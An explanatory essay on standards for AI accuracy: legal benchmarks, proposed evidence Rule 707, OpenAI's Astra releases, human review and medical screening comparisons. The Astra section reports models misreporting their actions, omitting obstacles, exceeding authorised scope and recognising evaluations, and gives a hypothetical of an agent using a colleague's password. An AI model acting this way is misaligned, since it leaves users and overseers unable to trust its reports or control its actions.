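Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, gives work a zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Pass rates of 10% and 4% would fit that claim, and so would 80% and 35%, but a law firm would plan its checking very differently in each case. Even a low rate of invented citations doesn't mean that the real ones support the argument, as HalluHard's tests of cited sources showed.

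### Machine evidence without an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert witness to show that the expert's opinion is probably reliable. A party that instead submits an AI-generated estimate of damages without an expert usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

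Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without a witness, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence in a witness's testimony. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the output would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a proper application of those methods to the case.

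The committee that drafted the rule gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If the report came from IDx-DR, the judge could start with the trial's error rates. But if the patient already had a history of retinopathy, the trial would provide little evidence about the result's accuracy, and the party offering the report might fail the requirement about applying the method to the case.

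The proposal sets no maximum error rate. A judge might admit a tool that is wrong 10% of the time if its maker has published good validation studies, and exclude one that is wrong 1% of the time if its maker refuses to disclose how it works. The excluded tool would be more accurate, but the judge would have no sound way of knowing that. *Ai Forensic Tools* predicts that hearings under the rule will require error rates, details of training data and validation studies, which many makers are reluctant to reveal.

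Lawyers disagree about whether the rule would cover too much or too little. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that it could impose the stricter test on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Other commentators pointed out that it would apply only when a party acknowledges that a machine produced the evidence, so it wouldn't help with a suspected deepfake. Some feared that only well-funded parties could afford experts to analyse a complex system.

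Many commentators found the draft's exemption for "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales, vague and unnecessary. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes law professor Andrea Roth's suggestion that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of all machine-generated evidence. This seems a better boundary because a security camera records a scene, while a program that identifies a face in the recording draws a conclusion that may be wrong.

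The US Department of Justice opposed the whole proposal, arguing that existing rules already deal with such evidence. One of those rules lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". However, litigators have warned that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value, so the existing rules may not be enough as judges now apply them.

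In June 2026 the judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees changes to the rules, sent the proposal back for revision. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they shelve it, parties can keep submitting such output without a reliability hearing.

### One Astra model withheld and the next released

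AI companies also decide for themselves which of their models are good enough to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its actions, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

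Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. Jain also described a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete.

Completing a task and staying within one's authority can conflict when an agent meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, but her account doesn't have permission to change it, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared file. If it uses the password, it completes the task but exceeds its authority. If it stops, the user has to sort out the problem herself. The agent would score higher for using the password if the test measured only completed tasks. But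 if the test counted only breaches of authority, an agent that gave up at every obstacle would get full marks.

OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra thus became the standard for its successors, so a later model that improved on GPT-5.6 Sol could still count as a step backwards if it did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

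OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was less than two months after the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from OpenAI's system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to those passages, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

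OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how it reported its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. This doesn't prove the company lowered its standard, since leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of an action, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done both far more often. In the quoted remarks, Jain gives no maximum rate for either fault. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to see whether the second met a standard that the first had failed.

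The fault matters for the work OpenAI recommends the model for. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as suited to valuation workbooks and investment memos, and says that its documents follow a firm's templates more closely. If the model couldn't open a source file and used last year's figure without mentioning it, a polished workbook would make the omission harder to notice. The post also reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK notes that this is a partial-credit score, so a model can earn points for work that a client would have to reject.

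OpenAI sets separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and crossing one doesn't necessarily prevent a release. GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was its first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Some users can therefore have access to a capability that others don't, even though they use the same underlying model.

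All these decisions depend on the model behaving in use as it does in tests. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. thezvi argues that a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but the card's finding doesn't show how much the behaviour differs. OpenAI could estimate this by having people check random samples of tests and real work, then comparing the rates of omitted obstacles.

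### What a human check adds

A developer can often get approval for a less accurate system by having a person review its output. The exemption for clinical software and the courts' treatment of filings both depend on such review. For systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance, the AI Act generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

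The value of a check depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an AI tool writes legal filings with 20 citations each, and every citation has an independent 2% chance of being invented.

| Share of invented citations the lawyer catches | Filings that still contain at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | **4%** |

A rule that a lawyer must review each filing covers both of the last two rows, although one leaves more than four times as many bad filings as the other. Looking up a case takes minutes, so a careful lawyer can catch nearly every invented case. Other outputs are much harder to check, such as the arguments about long texts that misled the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

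A second reviewer adds little if they make the same mistake as the first, as may happen when the system falsely matches a man to someone who looks almost exactly like him. A regulator that relies on human review should therefore measure the error rate of the reviewers and the system working together, on the kinds of cases the system gets wrong.

### Compared with whom?

A sensitivity of 87.2% means the eye program misses about one in eight people who have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen to patients without the program. If specialists would find 95% of the cases they examine, but only half of patients would make an appointment, they would find 475 of every 1,000 people with undetected retinopathy.

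| Arrangement | Cases found |
|---|---|
| A perfect examination for everyone | **1,000** |
| The program, for everyone at their usual clinic | 872 |
| Specialists, for the half who attend | 475 |

The program missed 128 cases but found 397 more than the existing service. A regulator could compare it with perfection or with that service. The comparison with the existing service is more relevant to a clinic that has no specialist, but the program may be worse for a patient who would have seen a specialist anyway.

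Patients with a positive result still have to see a specialist for treatment, so a clinic could meet every accuracy target and save nobody's sight if it had no way of getting them treated. If only half of them went, 436 people would get treatment, fewer than the 475 whose disease the specialists would have found directly. If 80% went, 698 would. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence on such programs comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy, not from trials that measure patient outcomes.

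Comparison with people can also set too low a standard. An employer might accept a program that rejects good job applicants as often as its managers do. But if ten employers use the same program, it may reject the same applicant ten times, whereas ten managers with different prejudices will reject different people. The program can therefore shut some people out of work altogether, even if its average error rate is the same as the managers'.

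### Useful systems without an accepted measure

Some useful applications have no accepted measure. A doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms might ask a chatbot to list rare diseases that would fit. Even if nine of its ten suggestions are wrong, the list could be valuable if the tenth is a treatable disease that she hadn't considered and can confirm with a blood test. The tool would still score poorly on the share of suggestions that are correct. A better measure would be how often the list leads doctors to a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, weighed against the harm from unnecessary tests. Measuring that would require a long trial because few patients have these diseases.

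If a medical chatbot needs authorisation as a medical device, the lack of a measure of its effect may keep it out of hospitals, even if it would do more good than harm. If it falls under the exemption for clinical software, hospitals can use it without anyone measuring its effect. A developer can influence which rule applies by describing the chatbot either as a reference tool for doctors or as a program that diagnoses patients.
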